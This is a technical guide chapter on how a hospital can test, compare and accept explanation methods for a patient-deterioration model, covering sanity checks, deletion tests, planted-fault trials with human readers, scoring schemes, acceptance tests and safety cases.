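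## Testing candidate methods on known faults

If the hospital has narrowed its choice to two or three explanation methods, it cannot tell which of them reveals faults by looking at a few explanations and picking the most sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that the output of some popular explanation methods looks strikingly like that of edge detectors. Edge detectors are old image-processing programs that trace sharp changes in brightness. They contain no model and learn from no data. Given a photograph of a bird, an edge detector outlines the bird. This outline will satisfy anyone who expects the network to use the bird, but it would be the same if the network recognised birds by the sky behind them.

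An explanation may seem sensible only because it matches what the reader already knows, so the team has to test it against the model. The table lists the main tests, roughly in order of increasing effort.

| Test | What the team does | Main cost | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Scrambles the model and checks that the explanation changes | A few explanations, or one retraining | The explanation may change and still be wrong |
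| Repeatability | Explains the same cases again | Repeated runs | The method may make the same mistake every time |
| Deletion | Removes the inputs ranked highest and watches the output | One model run per deletion | The altered inputs may be unlike real ones |
| Deletion with retraining | Removes those inputs from the training data too | One retraining per method and level of deletion | The retrained model may work differently |
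| Planted faults | Has people judge explanations of sound and faulty models | Dozens of trained models and days of reading | Real faults may be harder to see |

### Scrambling the model

Adebayo's team replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input. After each step they compared the new explanation with the original. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so an explanation that depends on that learning has to change.

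Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, and its combination with Grad-CAM both failed, because their heat maps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network was randomized.

In the integrated gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because the method multiplies gradients by the input image. But the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A person looking at the maps might therefore miss a change that a program comparing the signed scores would detect.

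In another version of the test, the team shuffles the labels of the training data and trains a second model on the shuffled data. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks until they memorised over 95 per cent of the random labels, but the networks did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. This version also suits the hospital's decision trees, which have no layers to scramble. The engineers would shuffle the outcomes among the patients and retrain the model. If the component gave nearly the same explanations as before, those explanations would not depend on what the model had learned about deterioration.

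Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so an untrained network may respond to it too, and similar maps from the trained and untrained networks could both be correct. They designed tasks without this problem. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation now passed, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one.

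In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) again found that explanations from guided backpropagation and several related methods barely changed when the model's upper layers were scrambled. Because they used ordinary photographs, this result does not answer the objection. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method is useless for debugging if its output does not depend on the model, but they doubt that the test is strict enough to choose between the remaining methods.

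Researchers still use this test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran it on a new method, found little similarity between the maps before and after scrambling, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result is too weak to support that inference, because a method that produced random noise would also give a different map each time. The hospital should drop a method that fails on a task like its own, but passing only qualifies a method for the next test.

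### Repeating the explanation

A repeatability test involves explaining the same cases again with a new random seed and a new sample of reference patients. If the ward code appears to lower a patient's score by 15 points in one run and by 3 in the next, the two runs would lead to opposite verdicts under the clinicians' tolerance of 5 points. Explaining 50 patients ten times each would take about 29 hours on one machine with the sampling version of SHAP discussed earlier. With TreeSHAP, the team would need to vary only the reference data.

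Sokol and Flach also ask whether an explanation stays consistent across different models trained on the same data. If it does not, the method may be unstable or the models may differ. The hospital can tell which by running a swap test on both models.

Other tests change the input slightly and expect the explanation to stay roughly the same. These tests need care because a faithful explanation sometimes should change. If the model adds 20 points when lactate passes 4, the explanation should differ between a patient at 3.9 and one at 4.1. A stable explanation can also be worthless. An edge detector gives perfectly repeatable results, and so would a component that attributed every alarm to lactate.

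### Deleting the inputs that seem to matter

If an explanation ranks the inputs correctly, removing the highest-ranked ones should change the output quickly. With tabular data, the team can remove an input by replacing its value with values from reference patients, as SHAP does. In the three-input example used to explain SHAP, the patient scored 60. Suppose method A ranks the inputs as lactate, ward, heart rate, and method B ranks them in the reverse order.

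| Inputs removed | Score, using A's ranking | Score, using B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| One | 31 | 45 |
| Two | 16 | 30 |
| All three | 10 | 10 |
| **Average** | **29** | **36** |

Method A does better on the test because the score falls faster. But the test fills in missing values the same way SHAP does, so it may favour SHAP over methods that treat missing values differently.

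A more general objection is that deletion creates inputs the model has never seen. If the team covers part of an X-ray with a grey square, the network's output may change because the square is unfamiliar, not because it hid evidence. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) cite research in which such tests ranked methods inconsistently.

One reply is to retrain the model without the deleted inputs, so that their absence matches the training data. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), by Hooker and colleagues. If accuracy falls sharply after retraining, the deleted inputs carried information that the remaining ones could not replace.

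At the hospital, this test could wrongly suggest that the original model did not rely on an input. Suppose an explanation correctly ranks the ward code as the most important input. The engineers delete the code and retrain, but the new model can infer the ward from bed type and observation times. Accuracy hardly falls, so the correct explanation scores badly. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since comparing five methods at four levels of deletion requires 20 trained models. As Krishna and colleagues point out, people often need explanations of models they cannot retrain.

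Checking a method on a readable model takes less work, because the team already knows which inputs the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models that used at most ten words to classify each product review, and LIME found over 90 per cent of those words. A simpler method, which removed one word at a time, did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction. The hospital could test its candidate methods the same way on an explainable boosting machine, although a method that succeeds there may still fail on a more complex model.

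### Disagreement between methods and between benchmarks

A team short of time might run several methods and trust whatever they agree on. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna's team interviewed, 22 said they almost always use more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

To measure this, Krishna's team compared the top *k* inputs in each pair of explanations. Feature agreement is the share of those inputs that appear in both lists, and rank agreement is the share that appear in both at the same position. If two lists of five inputs share three, but only lactate has the same position in both, feature agreement is 0.6 and rank agreement is 0.2.

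In one study, researchers applied six explanation methods to models for tables, text and images. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For a network trained on COMPAS data, which had only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement tended to increase with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model.

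How an image was divided also mattered. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole segments of each image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna's team then showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. They chose Kernel SHAP in about two thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

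Two methods can disagree without either being broken. The examples with different reference patients showed that two correct calculations can give the ward code different scores because they answer different questions. Methods can also share a mistake, so agreement does not prove that both are right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This may make the reports less confusing, but for such a model, agreement is even weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful.

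#### What a large benchmark found

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that compares 17 methods by 20 metrics, of which eleven measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity. Including the different models and datasets, the benchmark covers 7,560 combinations. The data were photographs and other flat images, three-dimensional medical volumes, and point clouds, which describe an object's shape by points on its surface.

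Expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines from the training data, was consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness. No method came near the top on every criterion and every kind of data. The rankings depended on three things:

- **The metric.** On images, DeepLIFT came 2nd of 17 in one deletion test and 14th in another. The two tests differ in how they remove pixels and score the result. For four of the methods, including DeepLIFT, the metrics agreed significantly more than random rankings would in only about 27 per cent of cases.
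- **The data.** LIME's median rank for faithfulness was 16th of 17 on images but 6th of 14 on point clouds. An image has many more inputs, and LIME first has to group its pixels into segments, which may not match what the network responds to.
- **The model.** Rankings mostly held up when Klein and colleagues changed the network. Grad-CAM and its relatives were an exception, probably because they read one internal layer, and different networks store different things there.

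A supplier could therefore find a metric on which almost any method scores well. The hospital should ask for results on several metrics, with data and a model like its own. LATEC cannot help the hospital choose a method for the ward model, because it does not cover tabular data. It also only ranks methods against one another, so even the best one may not be faithful enough to use.

A good score on these metrics also does not show that people can use the explanations to find faults. To test that, the hospital needs a count like the one in AuditBench (2026), made with its own readers and its own type of model.

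### Planting faults and counting what readers find

A planted-fault trial measures whether readers with an explanation can tell a faulty model from a sound one. The hospital could run it as follows:

1. Train 20 faulty and 20 sound models of the same type as the real one. To plant a ward effect, the engineers can alter the training outcomes so that patients on one ward seem to deteriorate more often than their blood values suggest. They should vary the ward and the size of the effect.
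2. Confirm with a swap test that each faulty model uses the ward code and that each sound one does not.
3. Explain the same patients with every model, using the settings planned for the real one.
4. Remove anything that identifies the models and put them in random order. Readers should not know how many are faulty or what the fault is.
5. Ask the readers to call each model sound or faulty, and to name the input at fault.
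6. Give a second group of readers the predictions and ordinary test results for the same models, but no explanations.
7. Count the flags on faulty and sound models in each group.

A reader who spends three minutes on each record and sees 20 records per model needs 40 hours to review 40 models. The second group, which works without explanations, is worth including because it measures how well ordinary testing finds the faults. If it flags 15 of the 20 faulty models and the group with explanations flags 18, the explanations may have added nothing, since a gap of three could easily be due to chance.

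The swap test in the second step matters because training does not always produce the intended fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) took images that a network had not assigned to a certain class and added the planted signal, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. They counted a model as faulty if the signal moved more than 85 per cent of the images into that class, and as sound if none of their signals moved more than 10 per cent.

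#### Huskies and wolves

The best-known study of this kind gave an encouraging result. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

In a test of LIME, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves. The classifier got two wrong, mistaking a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations.

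| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study could not measure a false alarm rate because the students saw only a bad classifier, so someone who distrusted every classifier would have got a perfect score. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the pictures may have improved their answers. The fault was also easy to see, since 12 of them had noticed the background without any explanation.

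Another experiment in the same paper did include a better model. Crowd workers compared explanations of two text classifiers, one trained on the posts about Christianity and atheism and one trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words. The first was more accurate on the original test data, at 94.0 against 88.6 per cent, but less accurate on real websites, at 57.3 against 69.0 per cent. People generally picked the second as the better classifier from the explanations. This is good evidence that explanations can be a better guide than test data that shares the training data's flaws. But a test on outside websites would also have identified the better classifier, and a validation team rarely has a cleaned model to compare with the suspect one.

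#### Readers who were unsure

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images of dogs in front of bamboo and birds in front of the sky. The network correctly classified 97 per cent of backgrounds with no animal in them, which showed that it relied on the background. The heat maps from all 15 methods clearly revealed this fault by giving weight to the background.

In the study with people, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for the sound model and 2 for the model that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the heat maps highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but some recommended the faulty model anyway.

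They rejected models with other faults, such as wrong training labels or scrambled weights, more firmly, but mainly because the predictions were wrong. The heat maps would have been little help in detecting wrong labels, because maps from a network trained with an image's correct label looked much like maps from one trained with the wrong label. Wrong predictions are easy to spot when the subject is dogs. A model that uses a shortcut like the ward code makes mostly correct predictions until conditions change, so validators would not have wrong predictions to alert them.

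#### Readers who did not know what to look for

The 2022 study is closer to the hospital's problem, because some readers did not suspect the shortcut. Adebayo's team planted three signals (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in networks that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or identified dog breeds.

Heat maps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the network relied on it. They often highlighted it for networks that did not rely on it too, which would cause false alarms. All the heat map methods performed poorly on the blur, which has no obvious shape to highlight.

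A reader who does not know about the tag may have only images without one. On such images, most methods produced somewhat different heat maps for faulty and sound networks, but a reader with only one network cannot make that comparison.

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed models. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only one of two groups received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely recommend".

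| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people had no warning, each type of explanation lowered their rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. That is the middle of the scale, and an undecided validation team may still approve the model. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected it. Somebody must name a concept before TCAV can test for it, so the method is of little use for a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

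*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a score for comparing how well all types of explanation do this. A good score would mean that the explanations contain evidence of the shortcut. The 2020 study found that people can be shown such evidence and still hesitate, so the hospital would have to test its readers as well.

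Adebayo and colleagues obtained all these results on images and say their findings may not apply to other kinds of data. A SHAP report on a table lists the ward code by name, which should make the fault easier to notice than an unexplained bright patch. But a reader has 100 inputs to look through, and the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues missed most of the problems in a table with far fewer.

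### What a flag is worth

Suppose the hospital runs its trial, and the readers flag 18 of the 20 faulty models and 8 of the 20 sound ones. Suppose also that one in ten of the real models it reviews has a fault of this kind. For 1,000 real models, the trial's rates would give these results:

| | Flagged | Clean report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 360 | 540 | 900 |
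| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The readers catch nine faults in ten, but only 90 of the 450 models they flag (20 per cent) are faulty, because sound models are much more common than faulty ones. Of the 550 models they report as clean, 540 (about 98 per cent) are sound.

The 98 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because 90 per cent of the models were sound to begin with. A clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to just under 2, while a flag raises it from 10 per cent to 20. A flag is therefore a reason to run a swap test on the input the readers named, but not to reject the model.

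Both figures depend on how common faults are. The validators of the ward model already had specific grounds for suspicion and put the chance of a fault at 50 per cent. For them, a flag would be right 69 per cent of the time and a clean report 86 per cent.

The trial is also small. If readers flag 18 of 20 faulty models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from 68 to 99 per cent. If they also flag 8 of 20 sound models, the interval for the false alarm rate runs from 19 to 64 per cent. In the unlikely case that the true rates are at the bad end of both intervals, a flag would be right 11 per cent of the time and a clean report 91 per cent, so the hospital would have learned almost nothing. To be 95 per cent confident that the detection rate is above 90 per cent, the hospital would need about 29 faulty models, and readers would have to flag all of them.

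The sample size for these intervals is the number of models rather than the number of verdicts. Ten readers who each judge the same two faulty models produce 20 verdicts, but if one of the faults happens to be easy to see, they will all see it, so adding readers cannot make up for having too few models.

### Why the rate may not carry over to real faults

A larger trial narrows the interval, but it still measures the rate only for planted faults. Real faults may be harder to find.

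Researchers usually plant strong faults. In the 2022 study, the planted signal had to change more than 85 per cent of the predictions it could change, whereas a real shortcut might affect predictions for only a few patients. A planted fault also tends to involve only one input, while a real ward effect may be spread across several inputs that each look harmless. In AuditBench, the way researchers trained a tendency into a language model affected how often the investigator found it.

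The people who design the trial choose faults they can imagine and probably expect the method to show. Readers in a trial expect to find something, but they may read less carefully in the tenth routine review of the year, after nine sound models. A detection rate of 90 per cent in the trial is therefore probably closer to the best rate to expect in routine use than to the average.

The hospital can make the trial more realistic by planting effects of 3, 5, 10 and 15 points and reporting the detection rate for each size. It should spread some faults over several inputs and ask someone outside the team to invent others. Old versions of its own models with faults that staff discovered later are especially useful, because nobody designed those faults to be found.

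If a test that takes less work leads to the same choice of methods as these trials, the team can use it for routine checks between trials. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reports one such match, in which a smoothed version of integrated gradients beat the plain version both in the paper's own faithfulness tests and on a model with a planted shortcut. A match on one model is not enough to replace the trial, so the hospital would first have to see it repeated on its own models.

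## Making the choice and accepting the component

The hospital now has trial results for several candidates and can choose among them in two stages. It first sets minimum conditions, called gates, and drops any candidate that fails one, however good its other results are. It then compares the rest.

### Gates

| Gate | The hospital's condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The hospital's own staff can run the method with the access in the contract | TreeSHAP, if the supplier keeps the trees |
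| Model type | The method works on this kind of model | Integrated gradients, which needs a neural network |
| Accuracy floor | At the agreed number of alarms, the model catches at least 78 of every 100 deteriorating patients | A one-page points table that catches 71 |
| Computing budget | The method explains the 3,000 patients who score between 35 and 65 in two days on one machine | The sampling version of SHAP, which takes about a week |
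| Legal demands | The system can give users and patients the explanations that the law requires | A closed model whose supplier will not describe its logic |

The floor of 78 comes from the hospital's current paper score, which catches 74 patients in 100. The doctors decided that a gain of fewer than four would not justify a new system. The readable model catches 80 and the boosted trees catch 82, so both pass.

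The hospital should not turn these conditions into scores, because good results elsewhere could then lead it to choose a method that nobody can run.

### Comparing the survivors

Suppose three candidates pass: a readable additive model, boosted trees explained with SHAP, and the same trees explained with a counterfactual search. The hospital scores each from 0 to 1 on four criteria. The first two scores come from the trial on 20 faulty and 20 sound models. With SHAP, readers flagged 18 of the faulty models and 8 of the sound ones, so SHAP scores 0.9 for fault detection and 0.6 for avoiding false alarms.

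| Criterion | Additive model | Boosted trees with SHAP | Counterfactual search | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detection | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Avoidance of false alarms | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Repeatability | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Running cost (1 is cheapest) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total, first weights** | **0.85** | **0.81** | **0.70** | | |
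| **Total, second weights** | **0.83** | **0.86** | **0.68** | | |

The additive model wins with the first weights and SHAP wins with the second. SHAP is 0.1 ahead on fault detection and 0.2 behind on both false alarms and cost. It therefore wins whenever the weight on fault detection is more than twice the other two weights combined. Anyone who has seen the scores can argue for the weights that favour their preferred candidate, so the team should set the weights, and the rules for converting results into scores, before the trial starts.

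The weights can reflect the consequences of missed faults and false alarms. Suppose one model version in ten has a fault. In 100 versions, SHAP would catch one more fault than the additive model and raise 18 more false alarms. If an engineer can dismiss a false alarm in an afternoon, it is reasonable to spend 18 afternoons to find a fault that could silence a ward's alarms, and fault detection deserves a heavy weight. If every flag delays deployment by a fortnight, the extra false alarms are much harder to justify. The trade-off also depends on how common faults are. If half the versions were faulty, SHAP would raise only two extra false alarms for each extra fault it caught.

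A lead of 0.04 is small for a trial of this size. If readers had missed two more faults with the additive model, the first weights would have given a tie at 0.81. The totals also don't count the two extra patients in 100 that the boosted trees catch. With results this close, the hospital can reasonably decide on other grounds. It might choose the additive model because engineers can repair it directly, while a SHAP report on boosted trees only shows the problem.

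### Criteria that depend on one another

A weighted sum can give a high score to a useless component. For example, a program that flags every model as faulty catches every fault, gives the same answer each time and needs almost no resources to run. Under the first weights, it scores 0.4 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.70, the same as the counterfactual search.

Confiance.ai, a French research programme on AI for critical systems, has a four-step method for this problem, described in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023). The team arranges the qualities it cares about in a tree, finds a measure for each, converts the measures to a scale from 0 to 1, and combines them. A 0 means that the quality is absent, and a 1 means that the system fully satisfies the criterion.

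Mattioli and colleagues point out that a weighted sum assumes the criteria are independent, when in practice they often interact. They suggest the Choquet integral, which gives weights to combinations of criteria as well as to single ones. With two criteria, and a weight of 1 for the pair, it is:

value = lower score + (higher score − lower score) × weight of the criterion with the higher score

Suppose the hospital gives detecting faults alone a weight of 0.3 and avoiding false alarms alone a weight of 0.2, because neither is much use without the other.

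| Component | Fault detection | Avoidance of false alarms | Weighted sum (0.6 and 0.4) | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Boosted trees with SHAP | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Counterfactual search | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Program that flags everything | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The Choquet integral separates the useless program from the others much more clearly, but with four criteria, the hospital must agree on 14 weights instead of four. For a choice among three candidates, setting a minimum score on each criterion achieves much the same result with less argument.

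Confiance.ai's method assesses the trustworthiness of a whole AI system, with explainability as one quality among many. Mattioli and colleagues found no agreed scale for explainability and had not finished the step that combines the scores. The method also does not supply fault detection scores, the measure the hospital most needs, so a hospital that uses it still has to get them from its own trial.

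### Which method for which question

The weighted comparison suits a hospital that wants one component for general review. For a specific validation question, the team can start from this table.

| Validation question | First choice | Main weakness | Check to pair with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model use the ward code, and for which patients? | The ward chart of an additive model, or TreeSHAP for boosted trees | Related inputs can share the effect | Change all the administrative inputs together |
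| What would have stopped this alarm? | Counterfactual | It covers one patient | Make the same change for every test patient |
| Could any combination of administrative inputs have stopped it? | Proof with a solver | It needs the whole model and may return impossible patients | Ask a clinician whether the returned patient could exist |
| Does the score rise sensibly with lactate? | ALE curve | Opposite effects can cancel out | Draw separate curves by age and ward |
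| Does the model fail a group that nobody has labelled? | Clusters of similar explanations | A cluster may be harmless | Label a few hundred cases and count the errors |
| Does an image network rely on a particular marking? | TCAV | Somebody has to name the marking first | Add the marking to some images and remove it from others |
| Why did last month's alarm fail to sound? | The calculation of a readable model | It needs the inputs as they stood at the time | Rerun the logged case and compare the scores |
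| Does a consultant's opinion suppress warnings from a language model? | Repeated prompt edits | They test only the causes that somebody proposes | Look for other causes in the stated reasoning, then edit those |

A second method is worth adding if it finds faults that the first one misses. Suppose the hospital runs both SHAP and the counterfactual search on the boosted trees and treats a flag from either as a warning. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 97 per cent of faults but also flags 46 per cent of sound models. If the hospital acts only when both methods flag a model, false alarms fall to 4 per cent and detection falls to 63 per cent.

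Mistakes made with the two methods may well be related, and the trial can show whether they are. Readers using SHAP missed two of the 20 faulty models. If readers using counterfactuals missed the same two, the second method didn't help detect any more faulty models. The hospital may gain more by using one method to identify a suspect input and a swap test to check it.

### Acceptance tests

The trial tested a prototype, but the hospital will validate its model with a finished product. Thales, a defence and aerospace company that helped found Confiance.ai, describes a two-stage development process in *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*. Engineers first design and check the model on development computers, then implement it on the machines where it will run and test it again. The first-stage checks include explainability analysis. If implementation changes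 the scores, even slightly, the explanations may describe a model that the wards do not use. The hospital's first acceptance test therefore compares the explanations with the live system's scores.

| Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Explain 3,000 patients and add up the contributions | Every total is within 0.1 point of the live system's score |
| Explain 50 patients ten times, with new seeds and reference samples | No ward effect moves by more than 1 point |
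| Retrain the model on shuffled outcomes | The explanations change |
| Explain 30 new models with a planted ward effect and 30 sound ones | The component flags at least 27 faulty models and at most 3 sound ones |
| Give another team the saved files for 20 explanation records | The team reproduces all 20 |
| Enter incomplete records and an unknown ward code | The component returns an error instead of a chart |
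| Run the full workload on the hospital's machine | It finishes within two days |

The fourth test applies the hospital's requirement for ward effects of 5 points or more. A program can check this requirement by adding up the administrative inputs, so the component should do better on this test than readers did in the trial, where they had to find faults of every kind. The test requires new models because part of the winner's score in a comparison may be due to luck.

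The supplier and the hospital should also agree in advance how to handle a narrow failure, because a component that detects exactly 90 per cent of such faults would still flag fewer than 27 of the 30 about one time in three. A component that detects only 70 per cent would pass about one time in 100. The hospital could allow one repeat with 30 more faulty models, provided that it counts the results from all 60.

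### If no candidate passes

The hospital should first check which condition the candidates failed. If the problem is access, it can renegotiate the contract or find another supplier. If every readable model falls below the accuracy floor, it can test opaque ones. It should not relax the pass criterion just because no candidate met it, since that criterion was based on the harm a missed fault could do.

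Sometimes the team can address the model's possible dependence on the ward without explaining the model. The engineers could retrain it without the ward code, bed type or observation times, then check whether the remaining inputs still reveal the ward. If they do not, the model cannot depend on the ward. The hospital could also run the model silently during next spring's renumbering, while nurses continue to use the paper score, and compare the model's performance before and after the change.

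If neither approach works, the claim that the score will keep its meaning when the wards change has no support. The hospital can either limit the model to a period with no ward changes and a fixed end date, or decide not to use it.

### The decision record and what reopens the choice

Staff who join the hospital in three years will need to know why it chose this component. The decision record should contain:

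- the validation questions and the explanation requirement
- every candidate, with the gate that it failed or its full trial results
- the weights and scoring rules, with the date on which the team fixed them
- the component's known weaknesses and the check that goes with each
- the program version, settings and reference data
- the names of the people who decided, and any objections
- the events that will reopen the choice

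The results of rejected candidates belong in the record because a later change may favour one of them. If the supplier speeds up the counterfactual search, for example, the hospital can recalculate the totals without a new trial.

The team should regenerate explanations whenever engineers update the model, as *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) advises. Some events require more than regenerating explanations.

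| Event | What the team repeats | When the choice reopens |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the same inputs | The acceptance tests | The component fails one |
| New inputs | The planted-fault trial, with faults in the new inputs | The new inputs are text or images, which may need another method |
| A new supplier or contract | All the gates, starting with access | Always |
| A ward move or a new group of patients | The swap test, with new reference patients | The component fails on the new patients |
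| An update to the explanation program | The same 50 cases in the old and new versions | Ward effects differ by more than 1 point |
| Staff discover a fault that the review missed | A fresh reading of the old explanation records | The records do not show the fault |

In the last case, if the old records show the fault, the readers missed it, and the hospital should change how the readers work before it replaces the component.

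### Using the results in a safety case

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Jia and colleagues built part of one for a neural network that predicts when patients can come off a ventilator, which is also the task of the two networks McDermid's team compared. Removing the breathing tube too early may mean reinserting it urgently, and removing it too late prolongs the risk of pneumonia.

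Their top claim is that the model meets its safety requirement, which is to make timely predictions of readiness. They divide this into claims about the data, the choice of algorithm, the training and the final checks, and keep dividing until each claim rests on a piece of evidence. The diagram marks unfinished branches, so a reviewer can see what is missing.

The evidence for the choice of algorithm is a comparison of six models. The network had an AUROC of 0.923, against 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. That is a good reason to prefer the network to those two models, but the comparison did not include an explainable boosting machine or boosted trees. The random forest scored 0.748, lower than the single tree. This is unusual and suggests that the alternatives might have done better with more tuning.

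For the training claim, the team had to decide whether to include patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours. It trained one network with them and one without. Accuracy was similar, but the networks disagreed about some patients. The team chose one patient whom the first network had wrongly judged ready, and estimated how much each training patient had contributed to that error:

influence = −∇*L*(*test*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*train*)

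*L* is the error on one patient, ∇ is its gradient with respect to the network's weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. A positive result means that giving the training patient more weight would increase the error on the test patient. Three of the 15 most harmful training patients had needed the tube again, and the team excluded all patients who had. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from one test patient, and the team kept the other 12 harmful training patients.

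The claim that the model uses medically sound inputs rests on DeepLIFT. The most important inputs were the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen fraction, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures, and clinicians agreed these made sense. However, staff choose the ventilator mode and the oxygen fraction. They may change both once they plan to remove the tube, so the network could be predicting their plans, as the early Epic Sepsis Model seems to have done.

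Jia and colleagues generated three counterfactuals for one patient. Each changed at least five of the 25 inputs, which they took as a sign that the model was robust for that patient. But all three changed the ventilator mode and added a successful breathing trial, a test that staff carry out when they are considering removing the breathing tube. A validator should therefore change only those two inputs, and then test the model on predictions made before staff began preparing to remove the tube.

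Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but not enough on their own, and that deployment will often need clinical trials too. For each explanation, they argue that the method was a reasonable choice and that its results support the claim. The hospital should also argue that the method detects this kind of fault at a known rate.

Without that rate, a reviewer may take a clean explanation as proof that no fault exists, which is the main danger of using an explainability component. If the team initially put the chance of a fault at 50 per cent and readers then find nothing wrong with the additive model, the chance is still 20 per cent at the trial's rates. That figure covers only faults like the planted ones, and nobody has a figure for other kinds.

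The wording of the safety case can prevent this mistake. Readers may take "The component found no ward effect" to mean that there is none. A better claim would be "Across 3,000 test patients, none of the changes we tried to the administrative inputs moved a score by 5 points or more, and a component that flagged 28 of 30 planted ward effects did not flag this model." A reviewer can check both results and ask which changes the team tried.

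### What SAFEXPLAIN built for cars, trains and spacecraft

A model may still have a fault after a review finds none, so engineers can design the system to limit the harm one faulty model does. SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project that ran from 2022 to 2025, took this approach. In its main demonstration, the AI influenced decisions but did not make them alone, according to insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025).

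The project also wrote *AI-FSM* (2024), an annex that adds steps for AI to conventional safety management. *EXPLib*, a software library from project partner RISE, links explanation methods to those steps. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project's account of its first 18 months, describes checks for three situations: the input differs from the training data, the model is unreliable even on familiar input, or the input contains too little information, as when objects overlap. In October, SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released another library, which runs varied versions of a model on altered copies of an image to produce several predictions for the same scene.

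The partners applied these ideas in three fields:

- For cars, SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) describes a driving system in a simulator. A neural network can misread the road, so a separate program monitors the quality of its perception, and fixed rules control braking.
- For trains, the aim was to detect people and obstacles on the track and near the doors. SAFEXPLAIN's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) proposes explanations as evidence for certification, but it sets out plans and reports no results.
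- For spacecraft, a model estimated the position of another satellite from camera images during an approach. The team added sensor noise, delayed frames and changes to the model, and AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* reports that the diagnostics detected every one. AIKO led this case, and its account does not give the number of tests or false alarms.

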